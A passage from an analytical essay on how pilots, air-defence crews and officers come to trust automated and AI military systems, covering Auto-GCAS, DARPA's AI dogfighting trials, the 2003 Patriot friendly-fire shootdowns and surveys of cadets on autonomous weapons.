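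The 17 activations also cannot all have been rescues. The ASASI slides, which the Air Force cleared for release in May 2017, list four confirmed saves up to then, so most of the pilots who reported activations must have experienced something else. Some may have set off the system deliberately to see what it did, some may have been about to pull up anyway, and some activations may have been needless. The proportions matter a great deal for trust because pilots care so much about needless pull-ups, but we can't work them out from the number of activations or saves.

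### Counting the saves

Because pilots seldom see Auto-GCAS work, they depend heavily on stories about it. The Air Force credited the system with its first save, of an F-16 over Syria, in early 2015. Lockheed Martin publishes a video from the display of a student's F-16 as it rolls upright and climbs while he is unconscious. Air Force Reserve Command describes a later meeting between a pilot the system saved, call sign Ocho, and the unit that had tested it. They met in a hall named after Major Aaron George, a pilot from the test unit who died with a photographer in 2001 when their F-16, which did not have Auto-GCAS, flew into the ground. The unit's commander said the system could have saved them.

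The latest count comes from the manufacturer, Lockheed Martin, whose Israeli branch head said on 2 December 2026 that the system had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to JNS's *Lockheed Martin to equip Israeli F-16s with anti-crash system*. The pilot count is higher because some F-16s have two seats. In 2021, Popular Science reported that the system had saved 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. At that time, the Air Force Safety Center credited the system with individual saves, and Lockheed Martin supplied the running total.

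Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* gives a lower count of 12 pilots and 11 aircraft, probably because it is older. EurAsian Times' *F-22 ‘Disaster Averted’* adds three F-22s to the 12 F-16s, including one whose pilot became disoriented over Alaska in June 2020. The F-22 has one seat, so including these three would bring the total to 16 pilots and 15 aircraft.

Each save is strong evidence that the system can work, especially when the pilot was unconscious and the aircraft would almost certainly have crashed. But a list of saves can't establish how often the system works, because it leaves out any emergencies in which the system failed. Even if the system had faced 12 emergencies and succeeded in all of them, its true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 22%. A pilot deciding whether to believe the 98% figure has to rely on the flight tests and the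 analysis of past crashes.

Sharing these stories helps because a pilot may not survive the failure that would teach her most. Squadrons can learn from someone else's emergency, as long as the Air Force publicises failures as readily as saves.

### An AI that flies the dogfight

Auto-GCAS takes control for a few seconds to perform one manoeuvre that every pilot recognises. The Air Combat Evolution programme, which the US military research agency DARPA began in 2019, would have pilots give up much more control, with an AI flying the aircraft in a dogfight (close-range air combat) while the pilot manages the wider battle. In August 2020, one of the programme's AI systems defeated an experienced F-16 pilot in a simulator.

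The programme measured pilots' trust in the AI both in simulators and aboard two-seat L-29 jet trainers. A safety pilot carried out the AI's commands while a second pilot, the evaluator, worked on battle-management tasks. Researchers recorded where evaluators looked, how their bodies responded and how long they waited before disengaging the AI. The idea is that a pilot who trusts the AI will concentrate on her own task instead of repeatedly checking the flying or cutting the engagement short.

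These measures capture behaviour during real flight, which is a large improvement on a questionnaire filled in afterwards, but they are all affected by things other than trust. A tight turn raises a pilot's heart rate no matter who is flying. Pilots look out of the window because they have been trained to for years, and an evaluator may disengage an AI she generally trusts because it has just made a bad move. A safety pilot could also refuse the AI's dangerous commands, so an evaluator who stayed calm may have been trusting that pilot rather than the AI.

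In December 2022, the programme moved on to the X-62A, a modified F-16 that AI software can fly directly. DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023) reports that the aircraft flew against simulated adversaries with simulated weapons and met no major problems, although it behaved somewhat differently than in simulation. It also describes the sensors in the L-29s and plans for trust-calibration flights in the X-62A, but gives no results on trust.

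The X-62A later flew dogfights against human-piloted F-16s, coming within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could switch off the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler (2024), in *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning*. This is impressive evidence that the AI flew well, but weaker evidence that the pilots trusted it. Their job was to let the test continue unless something went wrong, so even a pilot with serious doubts about the AI could have left it on.

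Kohler also reports that the team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over 21 test flights. This may be sensible engineering, but it makes it hard for pilots to build trust from experience, because the X-62A might have behaved noticeably differently from one flight to the next. The test pilots of Auto-GCAS, by contrast, repeatedly saw the same roll and pull-up, which they knew from their own training.

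Later tests also kept pilots standing by to take over. SlashGear's *How The US Air Force Is Training Its Missile-Dodging AI 'Pilots'* describes a joint project of the Air Force and Lockheed Martin in which pilots flew the X-62A and used a tablet to hand control to an AI, which then dodged simulated missiles.

### Uncrewed wingmen

The US Air Force also plans for pilots to direct uncrewed aircraft that fly alongside them. A pilot could be in danger if one of these aircraft collides with hers or fails to deal with a threat. In *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust*, Scielzo and Lin (2025) tested how people come to trust such aircraft. Their employer, the simulator company CAE, funded the study. In an F-16 simulator, 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each directed four uncrewed aircraft on four missions against enemy air defences.

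On each mission, the uncrewed aircraft combined their sensor readings into a confidence score for five possible targets, some of which were decoys. Participants had to attack the real targets and ignore the rest. They could check the readings of each aircraft, and after each decision they saw a message showing whether they had been right. They rated their trust from one to five throughout the mission.

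Trust averaged 3.8 on the two missions with better recommendations and 2.4 on the two with worse ones, and people followed the better recommendations more often. Scores on a trust questionnaire after each mission correlated moderately with how often people had followed the recommendations (r = 0.48). But better recommendations could raise both trust and compliance, so the correlation does not show that trust led people to comply. Participants' ratings during the missions had no significant relationship with performance.

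Scielzo and Lin also conclude that a system's accuracy at the start of a mission sets the level of trust for the rest of it. The evidence for this is weak. By their description, the system gave three good recommendations out of five in the mission that began well and two out of five in the one that began badly, so people may have trusted it more when it was more accurate overall. Their table and text also differ on which recommendations were good.

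They had more trouble finding signs of trust in the body. The simulator's metal shell interfered with the wrist sensors, leaving usable heart data only for the pilots. Heart rates around the messages differed from those at other times by less than a tenth of a standard deviation. The comparison combined messages that confirmed a decision with messages that contradicted it, so it could not separate rising trust from falling trust. Gibbs and colleagues (2024), whom Scielzo and Lin cite, had more success with eye movements. Their preliminary model used gaze to predict people's self-reported trust during a civilian search-and-rescue task. To learn more from the DARPA programme's gaze data than they could from a questionnaire, researchers will need to test the data against what pilots do when an AI makes a mistake.

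The simulator also gave participants better feedback than they would get in war, because they learned within minutes whether a target was real. A pilot who fires at a distant radar may never find out whether it was a decoy, and then she can't learn much from the system's recommendation, whether it was right or wrong.

When one uncrewed aircraft makes a mistake, a pilot ideally loses trust in that aircraft and keeps relying on the others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics* describes how Lyons and colleagues tried to help pilots do this by giving them different types of drone. The differences did not seem to affect pilots' attitudes or behaviour. Lyons was surprised, and suggested that the scenario may not have given pilots enough reason to treat the drones differently. The sample was also small, so the study could easily have missed an effect.

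How a pilot reacts to an error may also depend on how she sees her role. *The Complex Relationship of AI Ethics and Trust in Human–AI Teaming* reports interviews with 14 US Air Force pilots, who saw themselves as something like parents to a machine teammate that was still developing. They would feel responsible for its behaviour and might still trust it after it acted unethically. They expected to be less forgiving once they thought it had matured. To trust it again, they would want to understand how it had reached its decision, but they doubted they could.

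Pilots wanted Auto-GCAS, by contrast, to avoid needless pull-ups from the beginning. A pilot can perhaps be patient with an immature wingman because she expects to supervise it, while Auto-GCAS is most useful when she can't supervise anything. But the interviews were about imagined teammates, and pilots may be less patient with a real one flying close by. In April 2026, a prototype uncrewed wingman, the YFQ-42, crashed because of a fault in its newly designed autopilot, according to Aviation Week's *General Atomics President Explains Autopilot Fault In YFQ-42 Mishap*.

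### Tests without an enemy

*Make Automation G.R.E.A.T (Again)*, a study of French fighter aviation, argues for research with real operators, real tools and real consequences. Research on Auto-GCAS in the squadrons comes close to this standard. The pilots fly with the actual system, a single-seat F-16 has nobody else on board to rescue them, and the first credited save happened over a war zone. But the research relies mostly on what pilots say. Records of how often they switch the system off, or how low they fly with and without the arrowheads, would show how much they depend on the system.

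Even over Syria, though, the danger Auto-GCAS deals with is the ground, which engineers can survey in peacetime and expect to be the same during a war. An AI that fights other aircraft faces opponents who will look for situations in which it performs badly and deliberately create them. Its record against friendly pilots over California may therefore overstate how well it would do against an enemy, however many test flights it completes.

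The human opponents in the X-62A's dogfights were not trying to kill anyone, and the missiles in the later tests were simulated. A safety pilot also reduces the danger of relying on the AI. If the safety pilot corrects nine out of ten errors that would otherwise be fatal, the evaluator faces a tenth of the danger she would face without a safety pilot. An evaluator who relies on the AI with a safety pilot might reasonably refuse to rely on it without one.

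Researchers could make the tests more realistic without removing the safety pilot. They could tell opposing pilots to look for manoeuvres that confuse the AI, then measure how quickly the evaluator notices that the AI is performing worse. An evaluator who notices only when the safety pilot takes over would have been in serious danger on a flight without one.

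## What happens when other people also pay for misplaced trust?

An F-16 pilot who leaves her collision-avoidance software on mainly risks her own life. But when an air-defence crew trusts a system that mistakes a friendly aircraft for an enemy missile, the people in the aircraft can die. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, US Army crews using the Patriot missile system shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three aircrew.

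### How a Patriot battery picks its targets

A Patriot battery's radar tracks objects in the sky, and its computer classifies each one as, for example, an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals. The computer uses the object's flight path and other characteristics, including whether it replies to an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, a coded radio query that friendly aircraft should answer automatically.

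Crews can run an engagement in two ways. In semi-automatic mode, the computer identifies and ranks the threats but can't fire until an operator gives permission. In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it.

In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Automating that task made sense. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where a computer can mistake many more things for a missile, and the Army at first told units not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews used it against Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles because people had too little time to manage each step.

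### The Tornado

Shortly before midnight GMT on 22 March 2003, a Patriot crew in Kuwait was watching for ballistic missiles when a symbol on the screen indicated an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) query and got no reply. The track met all the criteria for such a missile, and the rules of engagement let them fire in self-defence, so they fired. They hit a Tornado jet descending towards its base, killing both crew members instantly.

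The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry. It found a series of contributing faults, including these:

- Patriot's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were very broad, because they covered missiles from all over the world instead of the ones Iraq was known to have. An ordinary descent could fit them.
- The Tornado's IFF equipment had a fault, probably a power failure that set off no warning in the cockpit.
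- The battery had no codes for a simpler, unencrypted IFF mode that all coalition aircraft used, although a power failure might have silenced that too.
- The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew reached headquarters through a radio relay and knew little about other traffic in the area.

The crew had about a minute to decide. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the Tornado's changing flight path would probably have led the system to reclassify it. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) gives the decision time as less than ten seconds. The two figures may measure different things, such as the time since the track appeared and the time left to launch, but the difference matters because a crew can check far more in a minute than in ten seconds.

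The missing IFF reply was also weaker evidence than it must have seemed. Silence suggests an enemy only if friendly aircraft nearly always answer, but the Defense Science Board (2005), a Pentagon advisory committee, found that IFF's encrypted mode performed very poorly in Iraq. It had also done so in many training exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.

### The F/A-18

After the Tornado was shot down, commanders wanted a second look before the system fired. Units stayed in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone returned a launcher to ready.

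On 2 April, Patriot units in central Iraq were protecting troops advancing under explicit threats of chemical attack when the system reported a ballistic missile. According to Hawley's later account, the tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered the launchers to ready, intending only to prepare them. But the batteries below him were still in automatic mode, and the first available launcher fired. The reported missile was a false track produced by electromagnetic interference between radars. When the interceptor turned on its own seeker to find the target, it detected an F/A-18 instead.

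An analysis by CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy, gives a different account, in which the system misclassified the jet itself. The operator gave the order without examining the track or noticing the available information that the aircraft was friendly. An early-warning aircraft was reporting the jet as friendly, but Patriot had not matched that report to its own track. Ding (2024), in *Machine Failing*, offers a way to reconcile the two accounts. When several Patriot radars close together followed the same aircraft, their pulses could create a false missile track.

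The pilot was Lieutenant Nathan White, aged 30. UPI (2003) reported that in his last e-mail home he had named avoiding American Patriots as one of his top concerns. He had good reason to distrust the system, but he still had to fly through airspace it covered.

### Two in 11

US Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the invasion. Nine were Iraqi ballistic missiles and the other two were the Tornado and the F/A-18, so 18% of the engagements were friendly fire. The Defense Science Board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably successful, and called Patriot's missile defence a substantial success.

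The crews' system was therefore very good at stopping missiles but much worse at recognising what was not a missile. Of the ten tracks they engaged as ballistic missiles, nine were real. The only track they engaged as an anti-radiation missile was the Tornado. The 18% error rate comes from only eleven tracks, so it is a poor guide to another war, and the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 52%.

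Friendly fire's share of engagements also depends heavily on how many missiles the enemy fires. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties, so crews shot down one friendly aircraft for every 20,500 flights. If Iraq had fired 900 missiles instead of nine, and the crews had made the same two mistakes, friendly fire would have accounted for 0.2% of engagements. An operator would then have had much better reason to believe an alarm, even if the system were no better at recognising aircraft. The board concluded that operating largely automatically, as heavy missile attacks would require, was poorly suited to a sky full of friendly aircraft.

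### When checking can kill

In the checking model used earlier, an aid is right 98% of the time, and checking costs one unit of effort and catches 90% of the errors. It therefore prevents a loss of L units in 1.8% of cases. This assumes that checking is safe. Suppose instead that the delay causes the same loss with probability q, because a missile arrives while the crew is still studying the screen. Checking then pays only if

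1 + qL < 0.018L.

If q is zero, checking is worthwhile only if the loss exceeds 56 units, as before. If q is 0.01, the loss has to exceed 125 units, and if q is 0.017, it has to exceed 1,000. If q is 0.018 or higher, checking is never worthwhile, because the delay causes at least as many losses as the check prevents.

Higher stakes then no longer encourage checking. With q at 0.02 and a loss of 10,000 units, someone who always checks expects to lose 221 units, while someone who never checks expects to lose 200. Even a crew that thinks the machine is wrong one time in ten should fire at once if the delay would be fatal more than 9% of the time. If a crew fires without checking, an observer can't tell whether it trusts the machine completely or has serious doubts but is afraid to wait.

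### Two losses, borne by different people

A single loss, L, is too simple to describe what an air-defence crew risks. If they wait and the alarm is real, a missile may hit them or the troops they are defending. If they fire and the alarm is false, they may kill friendly aircrew.

In 1991, a Scud missile killed 28 American soldiers in a barracks at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, after Patriot failed to stop it. A timing error in Patriot's software had made it lose precision over long periods of continuous use. Ding recounts that specialists knew about the error and had already written a fix.

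Let f be the chance that an alarm is false, c the share of false alarms that a check would catch, and d the chance that the delay lets a real missile through. A is the loss from shooting down a friendly aircraft, and M the loss if a missile hits. If we ignore the effort and assume that a prompt launch always stops a real missile, checking is worthwhile when

c × f × A > d × (1 − f) × M.

The table shows how small the danger of delay has to be to make checking worthwhile, assuming that a check catches 90% of false alarms and that the crew counts every life equally.

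| Share of alarms that are false | Lives in the aircraft | Lives on the ground | Check if the delay lets through fewer than |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 in 11 | 2 | 2 | 1 missile in 5 |
| 2 in 11 | 2 | 50 | 1 in 125 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 2 | 1 in 1,110 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 | 50 | 1 in about 28,000 |

A crew that cares less about strangers in an aircraft than about itself will check less often than the table suggests. But even a perfectly impartial crew might fire without checking because it is protecting 50 people, especially if it believes that false alarms are very rare.

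That belief makes a large difference, and the Patriot crews had little chance to form an accurate one. Operational tests before the war had shown that the system sometimes misclassified tracks, but the crews' training did not include this. They could therefore have weighed the risks reasonably and still have checked far too little.

The people in the aircraft cannot check anything for the Patriot crew. The Tornado's crew flew the published speeds and heights, and the navigator checked the IFF switches, but they could not see that the equipment had failed. Occasionally someone in the air can respond. Two days after the Tornado's loss, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, whose pilot mistook the battery for an enemy one and destroyed it with a missile. Nobody was hurt. Ding counts this incident among three friendly-fire cases in 12 engagements, or 25%, but the earlier figure better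 measures mistakes by Patriot crews.

### Did the crews trust the machine too much?

In 2004, Major General Michael Vane, who commanded the Army's air-defence centre, asked Hawley's laboratory how crews could stay alert during "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley and his colleagues read the classified inquiries, interviewed people who knew the system and watched crews train.

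They concluded that the crews suffered from automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The Army had encouraged it. Patriot's apparent success in 1991 had convinced people that it would not confuse aircraft with missiles, and units taught crews to react quickly and trust the system without question. Training was mostly rote drills, and the Army often put inexperienced people in key positions. The Army's own board of inquiry thought the system too lethal for crews with so little training.

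Hawley also blames designers' earlier decisions to automate whatever they could and leave the rest to operators, without checking whether a person could do it. He calls this undisciplined automation. An operator who spends most of a shift watching a computer work can easily lose track of the situation, and then has seconds to work out what is happening and whether to intervene.

Hawley knows the system exceptionally well and had warned in 1992 that the Army was heading for trouble. But the shootings vindicated him, and he began his research already knowing how they had ended. He infers what the crews believed mainly from their training and actions. He had no comparison group of more sceptical crews who faced the same alarms, so he can't show how many shootings more scepticism would have prevented.

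His diagnosis fits the Tornado better than the F/A-18. The first crew accepted a false classification, and the British inquiry agreed that their training had made them too quick to fire. By the second shooting, commanders already trusted the system less, which was why the launchers were on standby. If Hawley's account is right, the tactical director wanted to be ready to fire and either didn't know or forgot that his order would make the system fire by itself, so he never decided to accept the machine's advice. More suspicion of the missile track might have helped, but so would a control that did what he expected. If CNA's account is right, automation bias explains more, because the operator failed to look at evidence that could have shown the machine was wrong.

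Ricks (2004) reported in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* that the inquiry into White's death faulted operators at two batteries. White's father, a former combat pilot in Vietnam, said he did not hold them responsible. Hawley objected when an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director. He thought the board was using hindsight to judge people who had done what the Army trained them to do.

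### Or was it the software?

Ding puts the main cause much earlier, in how the Pentagon buys software. Contractors write it to a fixed specification, and soldiers try it only near the end, when changing the basic design costs too much. A known fault may then go unfixed for years. Patriot's trouble identifying aircraft fits this pattern, as do the known misclassifications that designers left for operators to handle.

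Ding and Hawley agree on much of this, partly because Ding relies on Hawley's research. Hawley, too, complains about a one-way development process in which problems appear too late. They differ more over what a better crew could have achieved. Ding doubts that experienced operators would have made much difference, since they would still have had little time or information for overriding the machine.

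The Tornado inquiry supports both. Tighter criteria might have prevented the alarm without requiring anything of the crew. But the inquiry thought that a short wait would probably have been enough, and that training had not taught the crew to recognise false alarms. A crew that understood how the system classified tracks might have known that a descending aircraft could briefly look like a missile.

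A 2006 Army test of new Patriot software, meant to fix many of the problems from Iraq, could have helped separate the two explanations. Friendly-fire incidents were still far too common in the test, according to Hawley. But the test unit's training had also gone badly, so it's unclear from the result whether better software would have been enough with a well-prepared crew, or better training with the old software.

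Ding's theory also doesn't easily explain why accidents happen when they do. He attributes them to the usual way of buying military software, but the same process produced the system that stopped nine ballistic missiles. He contrasts the accidents he discusses with software that the US Air Force developed in close contact with its users, and which worked well during the 2021 evacuation of Kabul. But that software scheduled flights, and its users had hours to repair a fault, while a Patriot crew had a minute at most.

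### The Navy's version

A comparison with the US Navy might show how much an organisation's attitude to automation matters. The Navy's Aegis system, which defends ships against aircraft and missiles, has much the same automatic functions as Patriot. According to *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), Army guidance from 2002 made automatic engagement the default for Patriot, whereas the Navy preferred human decisions. The Navy assigned several qualified sailors to identify each track and warned them that IFF equipment might not work.

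In 1988, the crew of the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* mistook an Iranian airliner for an attacker and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Aegis correctly showed the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending towards them, as an attacker might. They feared an attack on themselves. Their ship was fighting Iranian boats at the time, and an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship the year before.

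Kahn and colleagues' view that people gave the machine too little weight in this case may be too simple. Aegis did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare successive altitude readings themselves in the middle of a battle. One of its engineers had argued unsuccessfully for such an indicator in the 1970s. The system may also have reassigned the airliner's track number without warning, so when the crew asked about the old number, it gave them data on a different aircraft. If so, the crew may have believed exactly what they saw on the screen.

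We can't tell from either service's record which approach is safer. The accidents happened 15 years apart, against different threats, and nobody has counted how often each system's crews correctly accepted or rejected an alarm. The two approaches may also become similar when time is short. Under a 1991 Navy training manual quoted by Kahn and colleagues, if sailors have little time and get no correct IFF reply, "we must assume that the contact is an enemy". The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado followed much the same rule.

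The captain of another Aegis cruiser, USS *Gettysburg*, made a similar mistake in the Red Sea in December 2024. The ships around the aircraft carrier *Harry S. Truman* had just shot down two cruise missiles and two drones from the Houthi movement in Yemen, according to TWZ's *F/A-18 Super Hornet Shot Down By Navy Cruiser Investigation Findings Released*. *Gettysburg* then fired at two F/A-18s returning to the carrier because her crew had misidentified them as cruise missiles. The two people in the first jet ejected and survived. The second missile passed one or two plane lengths behind the other jet.

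The Navy published its investigation of the shootdown in December 2025. TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* reports that the ship's identification friend or foe (IFF) system and the datalink that shared aircraft positions had failed repeatedly, and that the sailors on duty did not know the IFF was down. The IFF problem involved software and affected other ships. Air Force Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) describes a long pattern of rushed training and failed equipment. *Gettysburg* had spent only seven of the previous 45 days with the carrier's group.

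The captain, not a computer, decided to fire, and investigators held him responsible because other available information should have stopped him. But machines supplied much of the information he relied on, and part of it was wrong or missing without his crew realising. The case therefore gives some support to both Hawley's emphasis on training and Ding's on software. It also shows that a human decision gives little protection when everyone involved relies on the same faulty information.

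### What the Army changed

After White's death, the Air Force, which had operational control of the Patriot units, stopped them from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. They didn't fire again during the invasion, so they shot down no more friendly aircraft. Iraq launched no more ballistic missiles at the areas they defended, so nobody learned whether the restriction would have kept crews from intercepting one in time. Hawley points out that such a missile often arrives too soon for a crew to ask permission. The rule protected aircrew but put Patriot crews and ground troops at greater risk.

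The Army later added a control called Weapon Safe, described in Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone* (2011). When it is on, operators have to consent to each engagement. Keeping the launchers on standby was supposed to give them the same control. Weapon Safe would probably have prevented the F/A-18 shooting if the director really did not mean to fire. It would have helped less in the Tornado shooting, because those operators intended to fire.

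The Army also began to teach crews that the system could be wrong and how to question its classifications, and it added situations like those of 2003 to their training. It tested a new centre for coordinating fire, so that two people in a van would no longer make the decision. But according to Hawley, training was not much longer by 2017, and the Army still moved people to other jobs before they became truly proficient. A trial of training built around difficult cases had gone well, but units adopted the new equipment more readily than the new teaching method.

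Later Army guidance, cited in Brookings' *Understanding the errors introduced by military AI applications*, requires crews to engage aircraft, helicopters and cruise missiles manually. They can still engage ballistic and anti-radiation missiles automatically, and typically do. This distinction makes sense if the system classifies targets correctly. But in 2003, Patriot classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile and the F/A-18 as a ballistic missile, so this rule alone would not have saved either aircraft.

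Hawley wants crews to learn which situations the system handles well, rather than distrust it in all of them. If an enemy fires many missiles at once, operators who insist on approving every launch could let some through. Learning when to trust the system, which Lee and See describe as functional specificity, is harder than learning a general level of trust, because crews need to practise with misleading cases that they may not meet in an ordinary year.

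Before an alarm, planners can load the right IFF codes, test an aircraft's equipment after take-off, narrow the criteria to missiles the enemy has, and give returning aircraft safe corridors. In the model, these measures reduce false alarms without increasing the danger of delay. The Tornado inquiry and the Defense Science Board recommended several of them. They also spare the crew from choosing between their own lives and those of the people in the aircraft.

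### When the operator is safe

An operator who uses AI to help choose targets may work far from the fighting. If she approves a wrong target, civilians may die, while she faces almost no physical danger. Because she can usually wait without risking her life, she has more opportunity than a Patriot crew to check the target, but less to lose personally if she doesn't.

She therefore resembles a participant in a low-stakes experiment in one respect. If she thinks only about her own losses, checking may not be worth the effort even when the machine makes many mistakes. To have a reason to check, she has to care about the civilians or expect her superiors to hold her responsible. Many operators surely do care. People in the experiment by Liehner and colleagues relied on the vehicle far less when it could injure bystanders, even though the bystanders were imaginary. But concern for strangers may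 fade over hundreds of approvals if nobody tells the operator what happened to those people.

Distance and time do not guarantee a careful decision. CNA describes a 2010 attack in Uruzgan, Afghanistan, in which a drone crew watched a group of vehicles for about three and a half hours. Analysts studying the video reported children, but the crew did not tell the American team on the ground, who believed the vehicles were coming to attack them. Helicopters fired on the vehicles, causing 23 civilian casualties. People made these mistakes without AI, and misidentification accounted for about half of the civilian casualties that US forces caused in Afghanistan. An AI that identified targets more accurately could therefore save lives, even if operators sometimes trusted it too much.

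Forces in Afghanistan reduced civilian casualties by making some decisions earlier. They studied normal civilian life in an area before an operation, so that soldiers were less likely to mistake it for a threat, and looked for alternatives to heavy weapons. CNA found no apparent increase in casualties among the forces themselves. Several changes happened together, so the effect of each is uncertain, but the results suggest that protecting civilians need not always put soldiers in more danger.

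CNA recommends using AI for this kind of preparation too. It could help analysts notice patterns they would otherwise miss. But if one AI uses faulty data to learn what normal behaviour looks like, and another uses the same data to pick targets, an operator who compares the two will find that they agree. She may then approve the strike more confidently, even though she has no better evidence for it.

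## What do soldiers say about relying on autonomous systems, and what do they do?

Hawley had to infer what Patriot crews thought of their system from how the Army had trained them and how the crews acted. Other researchers have since asked soldiers directly, though mostly about hypothetical wars and weapons the soldiers had never used. A few researchers have watched soldiers work with experimental machines on training grounds, and journalists have reported how Ukrainian troops use robots under fire.

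### Four kinds of robot

Galliott and Wyatt (2020) report a survey of more than 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy in *Risks and Benefits of Autonomous Weapon Systems*. They asked respondents how willing they would be to deploy on a combat mission in a team that included robots, and described robots with four levels of independence.

Few were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy with a robot whose operator controlled every function (3.3%) or with one that carried out some preprogrammed functions by itself (6%). Only 51.7% were willing or somewhat willing to deploy with a third robot, which could make preprogrammed decisions about using force within a defined area. Galliott and Wyatt write that a majority would not deploy beside the fourth, which was fully autonomous and could use force independently.

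In Galliott and Wyatt's own figures, slightly less than half of the cadets were unwilling or somewhat unwilling to deploy: 41.9% in the Navy, 48.2% in the Army and 50% in the Air Force, or about 47% when weighted by group size. The rest were willing or unsure, so "most would not deploy" is true only if the unsure cadets count as refusing. Galliott and Wyatt do something similar elsewhere, counting unsure Army cadets among those who expressed discomfort with the third robot.

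The cadets cared most about whether the robot would be safe (83% called this important) and whether it would identify targets accurately (86%). 75.5% worried about loss of human control and 59.4% about accountability. Between 83% and 89% saw reducing harm to Australian forces, allies and civilians as an important possible benefit, but fewer than 12% thought the same about reducing harm to enemy fighters.

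Nearly all of the cadets were between 18 and 24, and few could have had much operational experience. The question also left out what the cadets would have instead of the robot. The alternative mattered in an earlier survey of Americans by the political scientist Michael Horowitz, which Galliott and Wyatt mention. Opposition to autonomous weapons fell from 48% to 27% when the weapons protected US soldiers and worked better than remotely operated ones. A cadet who would rather not deploy beside an autonomous robot might still prefer that to deploying with no robot.

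### Nine attributes

Paul Lushenko, a US Army officer who teaches at the Army War College, tried to separate the reasons for trusting or distrusting military AI. *AI, trust, and the war room* (Lushenko, 2026) describes an October 2023 experiment with senior officers at the Army and Naval War Colleges. He reports nearly 100 usable responses in a shorter account for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

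Each officer read nine descriptions of a new AI technology that US Army forces were using in a large war against a powerful enemy. The descriptions varied nine attributes:

- whether the technology operated on the ground, in the air or in space;
- its purpose, such as strikes or collecting intelligence;
- its precision;
- how much of the work it did without human control;
- how many civilians died;
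- how many friendly soldiers it saved;
- how much it contributed to the mission;
- whether domestic rules, international rules or none governed it;
- which other country had adopted it.

After each description, the officers rated their trust from one to five. Because a computer set every attribute at random, Lushenko could compare, for example, the average rating of fully autonomous systems with that of systems under shared control. The other attributes should roughly balance between the two groups, so the difference in ratings estimates the effect of autonomy on trust.

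Lushenko converted the ratings to a 0-to-1 scale, where one step of the original scale equals 0.25. The table gives the main effects in both units.

| Change in the description | Effect on the 0–1 scale | Effect in steps of the five-point scale |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence collection instead of strikes | +0.07 | +0.28 |
| Highest precision instead of moderate | +0.11 | +0.44 |
| Full autonomy instead of shared control | −0.09 | −0.36 |
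| International regulation instead of none | +0.09 | +0.36 |
| High contribution to the mission instead of medium | +0.05 | +0.20 |
| Most civilian deaths instead of two at most | −0.31 | −1.24 |

Combining full autonomy with strikes had an additional negative effect of 0.12. The type of platform and the other countries using the technology made no clear difference.

Apart from civilian deaths, no single change moved the average by as much as half a step. Fully autonomous systems averaged 0.59, or about 3.4 out of five, slightly above the middle of the scale. That average includes systems for harmless jobs such as relaying messages, so it does not show that officers trusted autonomous weapons. Still, some of their comments were more negative than the average. One wrote, "I will never fully trust AI, no matter how good it is".

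Officers gave the highest ratings to shared control (0.68) and trusted manually operated systems less, so more human control did not always raise trust. They seem to have wanted the machine to do part of the work.

The officers may not have been rating trust as Lushenko meant it, which is a decision to use a technology because one expects it to perform reliably. International regulation raised the ratings as much as full autonomy lowered them, even though the descriptions stated each system's precision separately. Officers may have assumed that regulated systems were better tested. They may also have been rating how much they approved of the system. Approval would also explain why civilian deaths had a large effect on the ratings, since a weapon can work exactly as expected and still kill many civilians.

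The officers also read in the descriptions how many people would die and how much the system would help, which nobody deciding whether to rely on a new weapon knows beforehand. They faced none of the danger, even in the story, because they were judging a technology that other people were using.

In November 2023, Lushenko ran the experiment with nearly 500 cadets in university officer training. They trusted the technology more than the senior officers did and were more willing to accept lower accuracy, especially if the system greatly helped the mission. The cadets will probably work closer to the technology than the senior officers will, so it matters whether they still trust the machines after the first serious error.

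### Newer surveys

In *What is Human in Judgment?*, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) measured decisions as well as attitudes. In May 2025, 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point looked at pictures of aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide whether each was friendly or hostile. They then usually received advice, which they believed came from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers compared them with 702 young people from nine countries, all with some university education, who had done the same task in 2022.

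On the easier pictures, cadets followed wrong advice from the AI about 8% of the time, compared with 18% for the public, according to the researchers' statistical model. The paper's headline rates of 3.9% and 9.0% are lower because they are shares of all trials with AI advice, including those in which the advice was right.

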